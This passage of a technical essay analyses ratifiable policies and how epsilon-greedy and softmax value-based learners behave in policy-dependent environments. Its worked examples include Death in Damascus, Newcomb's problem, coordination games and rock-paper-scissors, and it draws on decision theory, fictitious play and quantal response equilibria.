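In *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, Halpern (2018) gives another example, in which a predictor puts $1,000 in whichever of two boxes, red or blue, she expects the agent not to choose. An even mix is ratifiable if her prediction varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities. No policy is ratifiable if she instead puts the money in the red box whenever she expects the agent to randomise at all, because every mixed policy sometimes picks blue when red is better, and each deterministic policy picks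 the empty box. This environment has no optimal policy either, since choosing red with probability 0.99 earns $990 on average and with probability 0.999 earns $999, but always choosing red earns nothing.

Halpern also considers a penalty for randomising, which he finds realistic because randomising takes mental effort. In rock-paper-scissors, even a tiny penalty removes every Nash equilibrium, since a player can always avoid it by choosing a single best reply. But a penalty that depended on a value-based learner's policy would lower the reward of every action equally, so it would not change how the learner compares actions. In the original Death in Damascus, with a penalty of 6 for any mixed policy, the even mix would still be the only ratifiable policy, although it would earn −1 and always going to Damascus would earn 0.

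### Three resting points in a coordination game

The existence of a ratifiable policy does not guarantee that a learner can reach it or that it earns a high reward. In Newcomb's problem, a learner can reach the ratifiable policy, but that policy earns a low reward. In Death in Damascus, the ratifiable policy is optimal, but an epsilon-greedy learner with shrinking ε cannot settle on it, because the policy requires mixing the actions evenly and the learner never does.

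In a coordination game from Bell and colleagues' paper, both players receive a reward of 2 if they both choose A, 1 if they both choose B, and 0 if their choices differ. The learner's opponent draws his action from the learner's own policy, so if that policy chooses A with probability p, the expected reward is 2p for A and 1 − p for B. Three policies are ratifiable: always choosing A, always choosing B, and choosing A with probability 1/3, which gives both actions an expected reward of 2/3.

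A policy that chooses A with probability p has an average reward of 2p² + (1 − p)². This equals 2 for always A and 1 for always B. The mixed ratifiable policy, at p = 1/3, has the lowest average reward of any policy, 2/3.

Learning tends to move away from the mixed policy at which A and B give equal rewards. At p = 0.4, A gives 0.8 and B gives 0.6, so the learner shifts towards A. At p = 0.3, A gives 0.6 and B gives 0.7, so it shifts towards B. The two deterministic policies are much more stable. If an epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 favours B, then B gives 0.9 and A only 0.2. Accurate estimates therefore give the learner no reason to switch, although it would get about twice as much reward by favouring A. Which of the two policies it reaches depends on its initial Q-values and early luck.

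The better resting point can also be the harder one to reach. Suppose we change the game so that a player who chooses B against A earns 1.5 instead of 0. Always A still earns 2, always B still earns 1, and both remain ratifiable. But B now earns 1 + 0.5p on average, so A is the better action only when p exceeds 2/3. A learner that starts with an even mix therefore moves towards B and ends up earning 1 instead of 2.

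### Relation to equilibrium concepts

At a ratifiable policy, the learner cannot gain by changing its actions while the environment's response stays the same. A Nash equilibrium requires something similar of every player, so the two concepts often coincide, but how closely they match depends on how the environment responds.

| Environment | Relation to ratifiability | Does a ratifiable policy pay the most once the response counts? |
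|---|---|---|
| Symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy | π is ratifiable if and only if (π, π) is a Nash equilibrium | Not always: the three ratifiable policies in the coordination game earn 2, 1 and 2/3 |
| Zero-sum game against an opponent who sees the policy and plays best responses to it | Every ratifiable policy is a maximin strategy, but not every maximin strategy is ratifiable | Yes, if one exists |
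| Users or a market that adapt to a released policy | A policy that is ratifiable in every state is performatively stable, i.e. optimal in the environment that its own release produces | Not always: two-boxing is the counterexample |

Bell and colleagues state the first two relations. A maximin strategy has the highest possible worst-case expected payoff, and in a zero-sum game one player's gain is the other's loss. A ratifiable policy and the informed opponent's strategy are best responses to each other, so they form a Nash equilibrium. In a finite two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy is a maximin strategy. But a maximin policy need not be ratifiable. If Death prefers Damascus in a tie, an even split is still maximin and guarantees the traveller 5, but it is not ratifiable because choosing Aleppo would give the traveller 10.

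Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, follows an argument by Robert Aumann to connect ratifiability to games. Suppose all the players are sure that they will maximise expected utility after receiving some private information, and know how they will break ties. Each of them must then expect to choose a ratifiable act. If they also start from the same probabilities, they are in a correlated equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by deviating after privately learning which act they are to perform. If they also already know what they will do, that equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium.

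### The Stackelberg alternative

A Stackelberg leader chooses a policy in a different way. Let V(π′; π) be the expected reward of following π′ in the environment that responds to π. A policy π that is ratifiable in every state satisfies

V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π) for every policy π′

whereas the leader looks for a policy that satisfies

V(π; π) ≥ V(π′; π′) for every policy π′

The first comparison holds the environment fixed, while the second lets it change with the policy and so identifies the performatively optimal policy. The leader can never do worse than a ratifiable policy, because it could always commit to that policy. In the coordination game, the leader commits to A and earns 2. In the example with steep penalties, it commits to p = 0.505 and earns about 0.5, whereas the ratifiable policy earns −24. In the original Death in Damascus, both criteria select the even mix.

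Commitment helps only if the leader keeps to it, and in Newcomb's problem a value-based learner that explores will not. A company can commit by releasing a fixed policy, but to choose the right one, it has to predict how the environment would respond to policies it has not yet released.

### Why some environments are not games

The Stackelberg criterion applies to any response by the environment. Describing the environment as a player in a game requires payoffs that make its behaviour a best response, and some reactions are hard to describe this way.

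The original Death goes to Damascus with the same probability d as the traveller. A player who maximises expected payoff mixes two actions only if their expected payoffs are equal. Death mixes for every d between 0 and 1, so he would have to be indifferent between the cities whatever the traveller does. But then any other behaviour would be an equally good response, and the game would not explain why he matches the traveller's probability. A modeller could give Death an extra task, such as forecasting the traveller's choice, with a payoff that rewards accurate probabilities, and let the forecast determine where he goes. This makes matching a best response, but only by building the observed reaction into the payoffs.

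Other drivers may react to a timid car in ways that no sensible payoff explains, but if their reaction varies continuously with the car's policy, a ratifiable policy still exists. The theorems require a stable rule that maps policies to rewards and transitions, but that rule doesn't have to be rational.

### The dispute over ratifiability as a requirement of rationality

The theorems describe which policies learners can settle on. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should choose only ratifiable options. These options are usually single acts rather than policies, and an act is ratifiable if, given that the agent performs it, it is at least as good as every alternative.

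Richard Jeffrey introduced ratifiability in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). He proposed choosing for "the person you expect to be when you will have chosen" (quoted by Halpern). Jeffrey's original theory evaluated an act partly by what it indicates about the world, so it favoured one-boxing, which indicates that the opaque box is full. He had come to regard this as a mistake, and ratifiability seemed to correct it because two-boxing is the only ratifiable act. According to Paul Weirich's *Causal Decision Theory* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey later conceded that the correction does not work in all cases.

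Gibbard and Harper reached two-boxing more directly, by evaluating acts by what they would cause. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, summarises this approach as choosing acts that promote good outcomes, even if they indicate bad outcomes that they do not cause. Gibbard and Harper used Death in Damascus to illustrate a difficulty with it. Whichever city the traveller decides on, the decision is evidence that the other city would be safer. No option is ratifiable unless the traveller can toss a coin whose result Death cannot foresee, in which case the toss is ratifiable.

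Harper accepted this consequence. He allowed only ratifiable options as rational choices and, as Halpern reports, called cases with no ratifiable option "genuinely pathological", so a theory need not recommend anything in them. Weirich defends ratifiability with a case from Andy Egan, in which an assassin knows that pulling the trigger would be evidence of a brain lesion that ruins his aim. A theory that leaves out this evidence may recommend shooting. Ratifiability includes it, because it evaluates shooting on the supposition that he shoots. Weirich still treats cases with no ratifiable option, or several, as an open problem.

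Skyrms offers a limited proof in favour of ratifiability. If an act remains ratifiable throughout the last stretch of deliberation, and the agent's probabilities for the states of the world given each act change continuously, then the act has the highest causal expected utility at the moment the agent chooses it. The proof does not guarantee that a ratifiable act exists. In Skyrms's Mean Demon problem, a demon predicts which of two acts the agent will choose and imposes a loss of 50 or 100 if the prediction is right. Neither act is ratifiable, and Skyrms thinks that an agent who sees this may as well take the act with the higher current expected utility.

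Skyrms raised an earlier objection, in 1984, that is harder to dismiss as a pathology. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz illustrates it with two boxes. Opening either one is certain to bring at least a dollar but is not ratifiable. The agent can also open neither box and receive one cent, and if the predictor foresaw this, she left both boxes empty. Opening neither is the only ratifiable option, but it is hardly the only rational one.

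Randomising only partly removes this problem for a learner. Suppose the predictor samples the learner's policy and, if she predicts that it will open a particular box, puts $1 in that box and $2 in the other. An even mix of the two boxes is ratifiable and earns $1.50, but taking the cent is still ratifiable. If the learner favours the cent and explores each box with probability ε/2, opening a box pays 1.5ε dollars on average. At ε = 0.1 this is 15 cents, so the learner stops favouring the cent. At ε = 0.001 it is only 0.15 cents, so the learner keeps favouring the cent.

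Much of the later dispute concerns regret. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that rational people should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions. He and Joyce agree that in some unstable problems deliberation ends in a probability distribution over the options instead of a single option. But Arntzenius thinks that if the agent then regrets the option that results, the regret counts against that option's rationality, and Joyce denies this. Halpern sides with Joyce. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, tentatively does too, because he thinks Arntzenius and David Wallace often miscalculate expected utilities when they defend mixed decisions. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both positions because they believe deliberation should settle on an option.

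Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett proposed treating ratifiability as a matter of degree. With two options, A's degree is the utility of A minus the utility of B, both calculated on the supposition that the agent chooses A. On their proposal, the option with the higher degree is preferable. In the original coordination game, A has a degree of 2 and B has a degree of 1. In the changed version, A's degree falls to 0.5 and B's stays at 1, even though both players choosing A still gives twice as much utility as both choosing B. In both games, the learner settles on the option with the higher degree from a larger range of starting policies. The degree is therefore useful for predicting which option the learner will settle on, but it is a poor measure of how good that option is. Jack Spencer makes a related objection that the proposal sometimes forbids an option the agent will in fact choose, even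 when that option has better prospects than all the others, given that choice.

Defenders of one-boxing argue more simply that one-boxers end up richer. Causal decision theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can also consistently recommend cultivating a disposition to one-box before the prediction, while regarding the act itself as irrational. In a policy-dependent environment, choosing a policy is like cultivating the disposition, and sampling an action is like performing the act. A value-based learner compares only actions, so it cannot make the earlier choice of policy. Aryal and colleagues therefore treat the limits on value-based learning as a reason to evaluate policies more directly.

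## How greedy action choice produces endless switching

In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is the even mix, which an epsilon-greedy learner never plays. With ε = 0.1, it goes to Damascus with probability 0.9 or 0.1, depending on which city it favours. Neither policy can last, because the favoured city gives an average reward of 1 and the other gives 9. Shrinking ε only moves the two policies further from the even mix. The learner will go on switching between them as long as it keeps trying both cities.

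### The switching step by step

Suppose the learner starts with Q-values of 6 for Damascus and 5 for Aleppo, and uses a step size of 0.1. Because it updates only the action it takes, each Q-value changes on average by the step size, times the probability of taking that action, times the expected reward minus the Q-value. In the first step, the value of Damascus changes by 0.1 × 0.9 × (1 − 6) = −0.45 and that of Aleppo by 0.1 × 0.1 × (9 − 5) = +0.04. The table uses these average changes and leaves out the randomness of individual rewards.

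| Steps taken | Q-value of Damascus | Q-value of Aleppo | City the learner now favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 5.00 | Damascus |
| 1 | 5.55 | 5.04 | Damascus |
| 2 | 5.14 | 5.08 | Damascus |
| 3 | 4.77 | 5.12 | Aleppo |
| 4 | 4.81 | 4.75 | Damascus |
| 5 | 4.47 | 4.79 | Aleppo |
| 6 | 4.51 | 4.45 | Damascus |
| 20 | 3.11 | 3.04 | Damascus |
| 50 | 2.08 | 2.01 | Damascus |
| 100 | 1.83 | 1.75 | Damascus |

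At first, Damascus's value falls towards 1 and Aleppo's rises towards 9. Damascus's value changes much faster because the learner goes there nine times as often. The two values cross at the third step. Aleppo's value then falls quickly while Damascus's rises slowly, and one step later the order reverses again. From then on, the favourite changes at every step and both values fall. The last rows all show Damascus only because they are even-numbered.

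An actual learner receives rewards of 0 or 10, not their averages. A single reward of 10 lifts a Q-value from 2 to 2.8, so the learner switches less regularly than the table shows. But the two cities are symmetric, so each is still the favourite about half the time in the long run.

### Why both values end near 1.8

Suppose both Q-values equal q and each city is the favourite half the time. The average change in either value per step is then

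½ × 0.09 × (1 − q) + ½ × 0.01 × (9 − q) = 0.05 × (1.8 − q)

so each step closes 5% of the distance to 1.8. With a step size of 0.1 the values never come to rest exactly there. In the average trace, each one ends up alternating between about 1.73 and 1.81. A smaller step size narrows this range, but the values still end near 1.8 and the favourite still keeps changing.

The Q-value of 1.8 for Damascus is an accurate average of the rewards the learner has received there. The learner makes 90% of its visits to Damascus while Damascus is its favourite and gives a reward of 1, and the other 10% while Aleppo is its favourite and Damascus gives 9, so the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8. But this average mixes rewards from two different environments, and the expected reward from Damascus is not 1.8 under either of the learner's policies.

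The learner's average reward is the same whichever city it favours, so learning cannot improve it. It is 20ε(1 − ε), which is 4.2 for ε = 0.3, 1.8 for ε = 0.1 and about 0.2 for ε = 0.01. In a fixed environment, a learner with good estimates usually gains by exploring less, but here exploring less lowers the reward because a more predictable traveller meets Death more often.

### When the opponent reads only the record

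Over many steps, the learner goes to each city about half the time, as the even mix does, but it earns less than the even mix's 5. This is because Death predicts the current policy, so he knows each day which city the learner favours.

Now suppose Death knows only how often the traveller has gone to each city, and goes to Damascus with a probability equal to the share of past days the traveller went there. If the traveller went to Damascus on 60 of the last 100 days, the expected reward is 4 in Damascus and 6 in Aleppo. The traveller comes to favour Aleppo, and the share of days in Damascus falls. As the record gets longer, each switch changes this share less, and the share settles at one half. Both cities then have an expected reward of 5. The traveller's probability of choosing Damascus still flips between 0.9 and 0.1, but the traveller now averages a reward of 5 because this version of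 Death doesn't know which city the policy currently favours.

The learner's gain depends on how little the opponent knows. If Death noticed that the favourite changes every day, as in the average trace, he could work out the current favourite and always go there. The traveller would then survive only on the 10% of days when it explores, and earn 1. Action frequencies alone therefore don't show how well a learner is doing, because one learner can earn 5 and another with the same frequencies 1.8, depending on what the environment responds to.

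### Sliding along a boundary

When step sizes are small, the random parts of the updates largely average out, and the Q-values follow a nearly smooth path. An ordinary differential equation usually describes such a path by giving one velocity at each point. In Death in Damascus, with 1/α updates counted as one unit of time, the velocities while the learner favours Damascus are

dQ_D/dt = 0.9 (1 − Q_D) and dQ_A/dt = 0.1 (9 − Q_A)

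where Q_D and Q_A are the Q-values of Damascus and Aleppo. While it favours Aleppo, the two cities trade places in these formulas. The velocity therefore jumps on the line where Q_D = Q_A, and that is where the learner ends up.

*Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration* (Gopalan and Thoppe, 2022) illustrates the problem with a single number that decreases at rate 1 when it is positive and increases at rate 1 otherwise. If an algorithm follows this rule in ever smaller steps, the number converges to 0. But 0 is not a resting point of the corresponding differential equation, because the velocity there is +1. The equation has no solution that starts at 0. The number can't rise, because positive numbers must decrease, it can't fall, because negative numbers must increase, and it can't stay at 0, because the rule requires it to increase there.

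A differential inclusion solves this by allowing a set of velocities at each point. Away from the boundary, the set contains only the usual velocity, but on the boundary it contains every weighted average of the velocities on the two sides. This construction is named after the mathematician Aleksei Filippov. In the example, the velocity at 0 can be anything from −1 to +1, including zero, so the number can stay there.

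*Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of boundary region. If the velocities on both sides point across the boundary in the same direction, the values cross it. If both point away from the boundary, the values never reach it from outside. If both point towards it, the values can't leave and have to slide along it. The weights in the average of the two velocities must then cancel the motion across the boundary, and they give the share of time spent on each side.

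In Death in Damascus, suppose both values equal q. When the learner favours Damascus, Q_D − Q_A changes at a rate of −0.8q, and when it favours the other city, the rate is +0.8q. If q is positive, both rates push the values back towards equality. The two rates cancel when weighted equally, so each city is the favourite half the time. The shared value then follows dq/dt = 0.5 (1.8 − q) and approaches 1.8. This agrees with the trace, where one step of size 0.1 is a tenth of a time unit.

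The shares need not be equal. In a variant from Bell and colleagues' paper, a traveller who meets Death in Aleppo still gets 5. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3 and has an expected reward of about 6.67. For an epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1, Damascus gives an expected reward of 1 and Aleppo 9.5 while the learner favours Damascus. While it favours Aleppo, the expected rewards are 9 and 5.5. The same calculation now puts both resting Q-values at about 5.54. At that point, the Q-values move back to the boundary about twelve times as fast from the Damascus side as from the Aleppo side, so the learner favours Damascus only 8% of the time. It goes to Aleppo on about 84% of all steps and averages a reward of 5.54. The long-run frequencies therefore need not match the ratifiable policy. They match exactly in the original problem because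 that problem is symmetric.

### How well the smooth description fits real learners

Gopalan and Thoppe's main theorem links the inclusion to the algorithm. It covers versions of Q-learning and SARSA that use epsilon-greedy choice in a fixed environment and compute Q-values with a linear formula instead of storing them in a table. If the step sizes shrink in the usual way and the values remain bounded, the values converge to a set in which the inclusion allows them to stay forever. They wanted to explain oscillations caused by this approximation, but the general result behind their proof applies whatever causes the jump in velocity. Death in Damascus appears to meet the general result's conditions, so with shrinking step sizes both Q-values should converge to 1.8. The policy still cannot settle, because if the learner favoured Damascus from some point on, the values would approach 1 and 9,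 and the learner would have to switch.

A jump in velocity alone does not cause endless switching. Gopalan and Thoppe also use the inclusion to give a new proof that ordinary tabular Q-learning converges in a fixed environment. The velocities jump there too, but only because the favoured action gets more updates. In Death in Damascus, crossing the boundary also swaps the values that the two Q-values move towards.

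Simulations provide some evidence that the smooth description predicts what learners with ordinary step sizes do. Banchio and Mantegazza ran pairs of epsilon-greedy Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player always scores higher by defecting, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. With a step size of 0.05, many pairs alternated irregularly between cooperation and defection. The smooth description has a resting point where both actions have the same Q-value, and the share of time it predicts the learners spend cooperating there closely matched the simulations. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the same kind of resting point for a similar game and finds that the learners favour cooperation more than half the time there.

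Both derivations assume that the two learners start with identical Q-values. Without that assumption there are four values to follow, and Banchio and Mantegazza report chaotic behaviour in various settings. Death in Damascus avoids this complication because it has one learner and two values. The modelling choices also matter. Banchio and Mantegazza point out that two earlier continuous-time models of epsilon-greedy learners are inconsistent with each other, one from *Dynamic Analysis of Multiagent Q-learning* and the other from *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration* by Wunder, Littman and Babes.

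### Which action frequencies are possible

If the policy never settles, the action frequencies may still converge. Bell and colleagues prove three conditions that any such limit must meet. They consider problems with one state and γ = 0, and learners whose probability of exploring shrinks to zero. Let q_a(b) be the expected reward for taking action b when the policy always takes action a. If the frequencies converge, then:

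- By Theorem 7, q_a(a) is the same for every action a with a positive limit frequency. In other words, all these actions are equally good when the policy always takes them.
- By Theorem 8, if two or more actions have positive limit frequencies, each such action a has a rival b for which q_a(b) is at least q_a(a).
- Theorem 9 concerns an action b that the learner tries infinitely often but with a limit frequency of zero. Let U be the common reward from Theorem 7. Suppose that almost all the exploratory tries of b happen while the policy is close to always taking one of the actions with positive limit frequency. Then either q_a(b) is at most U for at least one of those actions a, or q_b(b) is below U.

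Theorem 7 resembles weak ratifiability, but it compares each action under a different policy. This is because the learner spends nearly all its time close to one deterministic policy or another, so each action's Q-value mainly reflects the reward it gives as the favourite. Theorem 8 holds because otherwise, once the learner favoured a, every alternative would look worse and the learner would stay with a forever. By Theorem 9, an action can fade out only if it looks no better than U when the learner tries it under at least some of the favourites, or if it looks good when tried but gives too little reward once it becomes the favourite.

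In Death in Damascus, a traveller who always goes to the same city earns 0, and would earn 10 by going to the other one. Theorems 7 and 8 therefore allow both cities to have positive frequencies. Theorem 9 excludes a limit in which one city fades out, because the unused city would look worth 10, which is more than U = 0, and would earn the traveller 0 as the favourite, which is not below U. The theorems do not determine the two frequencies, which are equal because the cities are symmetric. The learner ends up close to a deterministic policy at almost every step, so its average reward tends to U = 0 as ε shrinks to zero, even though the frequencies look like those of the best policy.

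In the variant with a reward of 5 for meeting Death in Aleppo, always going to Aleppo yields 5 and always going to Damascus yields 0, so by Theorem 7 the two actions cannot both have positive limit frequencies. Theorem 9 rules out Damascus as the only action with a positive limit frequency, because Aleppo would then look worth 10 and would still yield 5 once the learner favoured it. The theorem allows Aleppo to be the only such action, because Damascus would look worth 10 but yield 0 once the learner favoured it. If the frequencies converge, the learner must therefore go to Aleppo on almost all days and receive an average reward of 5. Its policy still does not converge to "always Aleppo", because that policy is not ratifiable. The learner keeps returning to Damascus for brief periods, which take up a share of its time that tends to zero.

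In Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing gives a reward of 10 and always two-boxing gives 5, so Theorem 7 rules out any limit in which the learner takes both actions with positive frequency. The conditions allow either action alone, so they don't determine which one the learner ends up taking.

### Rock-paper-scissors with a heavy loss

The theorems give conditions that the frequencies must satisfy if they converge, but Bell and colleagues believe that in some environments they don't converge. Their example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the learner gets 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The opponent chooses each action with the same probability as the learner's current policy does.

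Bell and colleagues tested an epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.01 that used each action's average past reward as its Q-value. In all five runs they plot, the learner moved from one favourite action to another, and the oscillation's periods grew longer and longer. Their plot of the expected changes in the action frequencies also shows no attracting point. They could not prove that the frequencies fail to converge, so this remains a conjecture.

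A rough calculation suggests why the periods lengthen. While the learner favours rock, so does its opponent. Rock then yields a reward of about −0.05, paper yields 0.94 and scissors yields about −9.9. The learner's occasional tries soon make paper look best, but they also give scissors a very low average. Once the learner favours paper, scissors yields 0.94. It takes about ten such tries to make up for each one that lost nearly 10, so the learner must favour paper for roughly ten times as long as it favoured rock before scissors can take over. By then rock also has a low average, so the next period has to be about ten times longer again.

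Each spell therefore takes up most of the learner's history so far and shifts the action frequencies towards the action it currently favours. This requires Q-values that average all past rewards. With a fixed step size, old losses fade from the Q-values, so by the same reasoning the spells have roughly constant length. The frequencies could then approach one third each, although the policy would still cycle.

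In this game, the learner earns more by failing to settle than it would by settling on the only ratifiable policy. That policy chooses each action with probability 1/3 and earns −3 on average, because a loss subtracts ten times what a win adds. The epsilon-greedy learner nearly always draws against an opponent who shares its favourite action, and earns about −0.09. In Death in Damascus, by contrast, Death can exploit a strong favourite, so whether endless switching hurts the learner depends on how the environment responds to a predictable policy.

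### Fictitious play

Game theorists have studied a similar learning rule, fictitious play, since George Brown described it in 1951. Each player counts the opponent's past actions, assumes the opponent will draw the next action at random with those frequencies, and chooses a best response. That response is the action that would have earned the highest average reward against the opponent's whole history. A fictitious player therefore resembles a greedy value-based learner that averages all past rewards, except that it updates its value estimate for every action at every step, so it does not need to explore.

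Also in 1951, Julia Robinson proved that the players' action frequencies in fictitious play converge in every finite two-player zero-sum game, although each player normally picks a single action at each step. Suppose Death earns 10 for meeting the traveller and 0 otherwise, and both use fictitious play. Their payoffs always add up to 10, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game. Each player's frequencies approach one half, and one can show that the traveller's average reward approaches 5. Switching does no lasting harm here, as with the version of Death who matches the traveller's record, because the opponent responds to the average of past play rather than the current choice.

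Bell and colleagues cite two further results on fictitious play. If it converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, which parallels their theorem on ratifiable policies. It is also guaranteed to converge in nearly all two-player games where each player has two actions, even if the games are not zero-sum.

Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can fail to converge even when each player has only three actions. A common version of his example is a rock-paper-scissors game in which a win scores 1 and a draw or loss scores 0. The game is not zero-sum, because the winner gains a point while the loser scores the same as in a draw. Suppose the first player favours rock and the second favours paper. The second player keeps winning until the first has seen enough paper to switch to scissors. The first player then wins until the second switches to rock, and the first eventually responds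 with paper. Play continues this way through all six combinations in which somebody wins.

Because each player responds to the whole history, each spell between switches lasts longer than the one before. Counting the plays needed for each switch gives a ratio of about 1.47 once the cycle is established. Every spell therefore remains a substantial share of all past play, and the frequencies keep circling the equilibrium, where both players would choose each action a third of the time. As in the game with the heavy loss, the combined payoff is higher in the cycle than at the equilibrium. Every round of the cycle has a winner, so the players' payoffs add up to 1 per round, compared with 2/3 at the equilibrium, where a third of the rounds end in a draw.

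## When softmax exploration restores a stable policy

An epsilon-greedy traveller in Death in Damascus cannot settle because it never plays the even mix. A softmax traveller plays the even mix whenever its two Q-values are equal, and a small gap between them changes its policy only slightly. This guarantees that a resting point exists, but the learner may not reach it. In some environments the learner reaches it if the step size is small enough, while in others the policy moves away from its only resting point unless the temperature is high.

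### A resting point at every temperature

Under softmax, the policy is a continuous function of the Q-values. If the environment also responds continuously to the policy, then the map H from a table of Q-values to its targets is continuous. If rewards lie between 0 and 10 and every Q-value lies between 0 and 10/(1 − γ), then every target lies in that same range. H therefore maps a bounded box to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, at every positive temperature at least one table of Q-values equals its own targets. In Death in Damascus, both Q-values are 5 at the fixed point. Epsilon-greedy choice has no fixed point there, because the favoured city always has the lower target.

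In a one-state problem with γ = 0, each Q-value at the fixed point is the action's mean reward r(a, π), so the policy satisfies

π(a) = exp(r(a, π)/τ) / Σ_b exp(r(b, π)/τ)

This is the condition for a quantal response equilibrium, which *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) introduced to describe players who make mistakes. Each player tends to choose actions with higher expected payoffs, but sometimes makes mistakes, and assumes that the others do the same. In the softmax version, every player has an equation like the one above, with payoffs that depend on what the others actually play. If the opponent copies the learner's policy, a single equation is enough.

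At a very high temperature, differences in reward hardly matter and the equilibrium is close to uniform play. McKelvey and Palfrey prove that softmax equilibria approach Nash equilibria as the temperature approaches zero. In nearly all games, the path of softmax equilibria that starts from uniform play at high temperatures ends at a single Nash equilibrium.

In the coordination game, matching on A gives a reward of 2 and matching on B gives a reward of 1. At a temperature of 1, the only equilibrium chooses A with a probability of about 0.80. Two more equilibria appear once the temperature drops below about 0.32, and at 0.25 the three equilibria choose A with probabilities of 0.9997, 0.235 and 0.024. As the temperature falls, the path of equilibria that begins at uniform play leads to always choosing A, so a learner that starts at a high temperature and lowers it slowly should end up there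 whatever its initial Q-values.

In the changed version of the game, where choosing B against A gives a reward of 1.5, the path leads to always B, although always A still earns twice as much. Against an even mix, B earns 1.25 and A earns 1. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists this as a general limitation of noisy independent learners, which select the risk-dominant equilibrium rather than the one with the highest payoff. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against an even mix.

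### Overshooting in Death in Damascus

Suppose the traveller updates both Q-values at every step with their mean rewards. Let x be the Q-value of Damascus minus that of Aleppo, and d the probability of going to Damascus. The difference between the two targets is 10(1 − d) − 10d = 10 − 20d. When x is small, softmax gives d ≈ 1/2 + x/(4τ), so this difference is about −5x/τ. One update with step size α then changes the gap to

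x + α(−5x/τ − x) = [1 − α(1 + 5/τ)] · x

The gap shrinks if the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, which requires

α(1 + 5/τ) < 2

The temperature must exceed 5/19, or about 0.26, with a step size of 0.1, and 5 with a step size of 1. The contraction bound also stopped guaranteeing convergence at a temperature of 5.

Suppose the step size is 0.1 and the gap starts at 0.1. At temperature 1, the gap shrinks to 0.04 and then to 0.016. At temperature 0.3, it changes sign at every step, to −0.075 and then 0.057, but still shrinks toward zero. At temperature 0.2, it changes sign and grows, to −0.15 and then 0.23, until it alternates between about 0.40 and −0.40. The traveller then goes to Damascus with probability 0.88 on one day and 0.12 on the next, and earns about 2.1 on average instead of 5.

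This cycle occurs only because each update moves the gap in the right direction but too far, so smaller steps eliminate it. At temperature 0.2, any step size below about 0.077 is small enough, and step sizes that shrink towards zero eventually become small enough at any fixed positive temperature. If rewards are randomly 0 or 10 and the step size stays constant, the noise keeps pushing the policy off the even mix, so it hovers nearby. Shrinking steps average out the noise and let the policy settle.

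In a one-state problem with two actions and γ = 0, small steps work because the policy depends only on the gap between the two Q-values. When the steps are very small, this gap changes smoothly, and its current value determines whether it rises or falls. It can't rise through a value and later fall back through it, so it can't cycle. The argument requires both Q-values to update at the same rate. It fails for three actions, where there are two independent gaps and the policy can cycle.

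### A cycle that smaller steps do not cure

Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, in which a loss subtracts ten times as much reward as a win adds, has a different kind of cycle. Suppose a learner that mixes evenly starts to play rock slightly more often, with probability 1/3 + 0.01, and reduces the other two actions equally. Each action's mean reward was −3, but now rock yields −2.955, paper −2.94 and scissors −3.105. Rock has improved because the opponent plays paper and scissors less often, and the losses avoided outweigh the wins missed, so the learner's deviation reinforces itself. Paper has improved even more, so the policy also shifts towards paper.

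If the penalty for a loss is only 1, the same deviation leaves the reward for rock at 0, raises the reward for paper to 0.015 and lowers the reward for scissors to −0.015. The policy still shifts towards paper, but nothing reinforces the extra rock, and the deviation fades as the Q-values move towards their targets.

A linear approximation around uniform play shows which effect wins at a given temperature. The calculation is not from a published paper, and it again assumes that the learner updates every Q-value at each step with its mean reward. Near uniform play, softmax turns a small deviation in the Q-values into a deviation in the probabilities that is 3τ times smaller, as long as the Q-value deviations sum to zero. If a loss costs ℓ, the rewards respond to the probabilities by stretching the deviation and rotating it, which amounts to multiplying it by the complex number (ℓ − 1)/2 ±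 i(ℓ + 1)√3/2. Finally, the update subtracts the current deviation. With 1/α updates as one unit of time, the resulting eigenvalue is

λ = [(ℓ − 1)/2 ± i(ℓ + 1)√3/2] / (3τ) − 1

The real part of λ is how fast a deviation grows, and the imaginary part is how fast it rotates. For ℓ = 10, the real part is 1.5/τ − 1, so uniform play repels the policy at temperatures below 1.5 and attracts it at higher ones. For ℓ = 1, the real part is −1, so uniform play attracts the policy at every temperature, given small enough steps.

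At temperatures below 1.5, a smaller step size slows the cycle but doesn't stop it. At temperature 1 and step size 0.01, the policy takes about 200 updates to circle uniform play once, and its distance from uniform play roughly triples in that time. At step size 0.001, one circuit takes about 2,000 updates, and the distance still grows by a factor of about 2.7.

Comparing the three actions' rewards shows that uniform play is the only quantal response equilibrium of this game at any temperature, so the policy cannot settle anywhere else. The Q-values stay bounded, and the two independent differences between them move in a plane. By the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a smooth path in a bounded region of the plane that stays away from fixed points must approach a closed loop. With very small steps and a fixed temperature below the threshold of 1.5, the average motion therefore approaches a limit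 cycle. Updating only the Q-value of the action taken doesn't change the threshold, because near uniform play the learner takes all three actions about equally often, so only the speed of learning changes, falling to a third.

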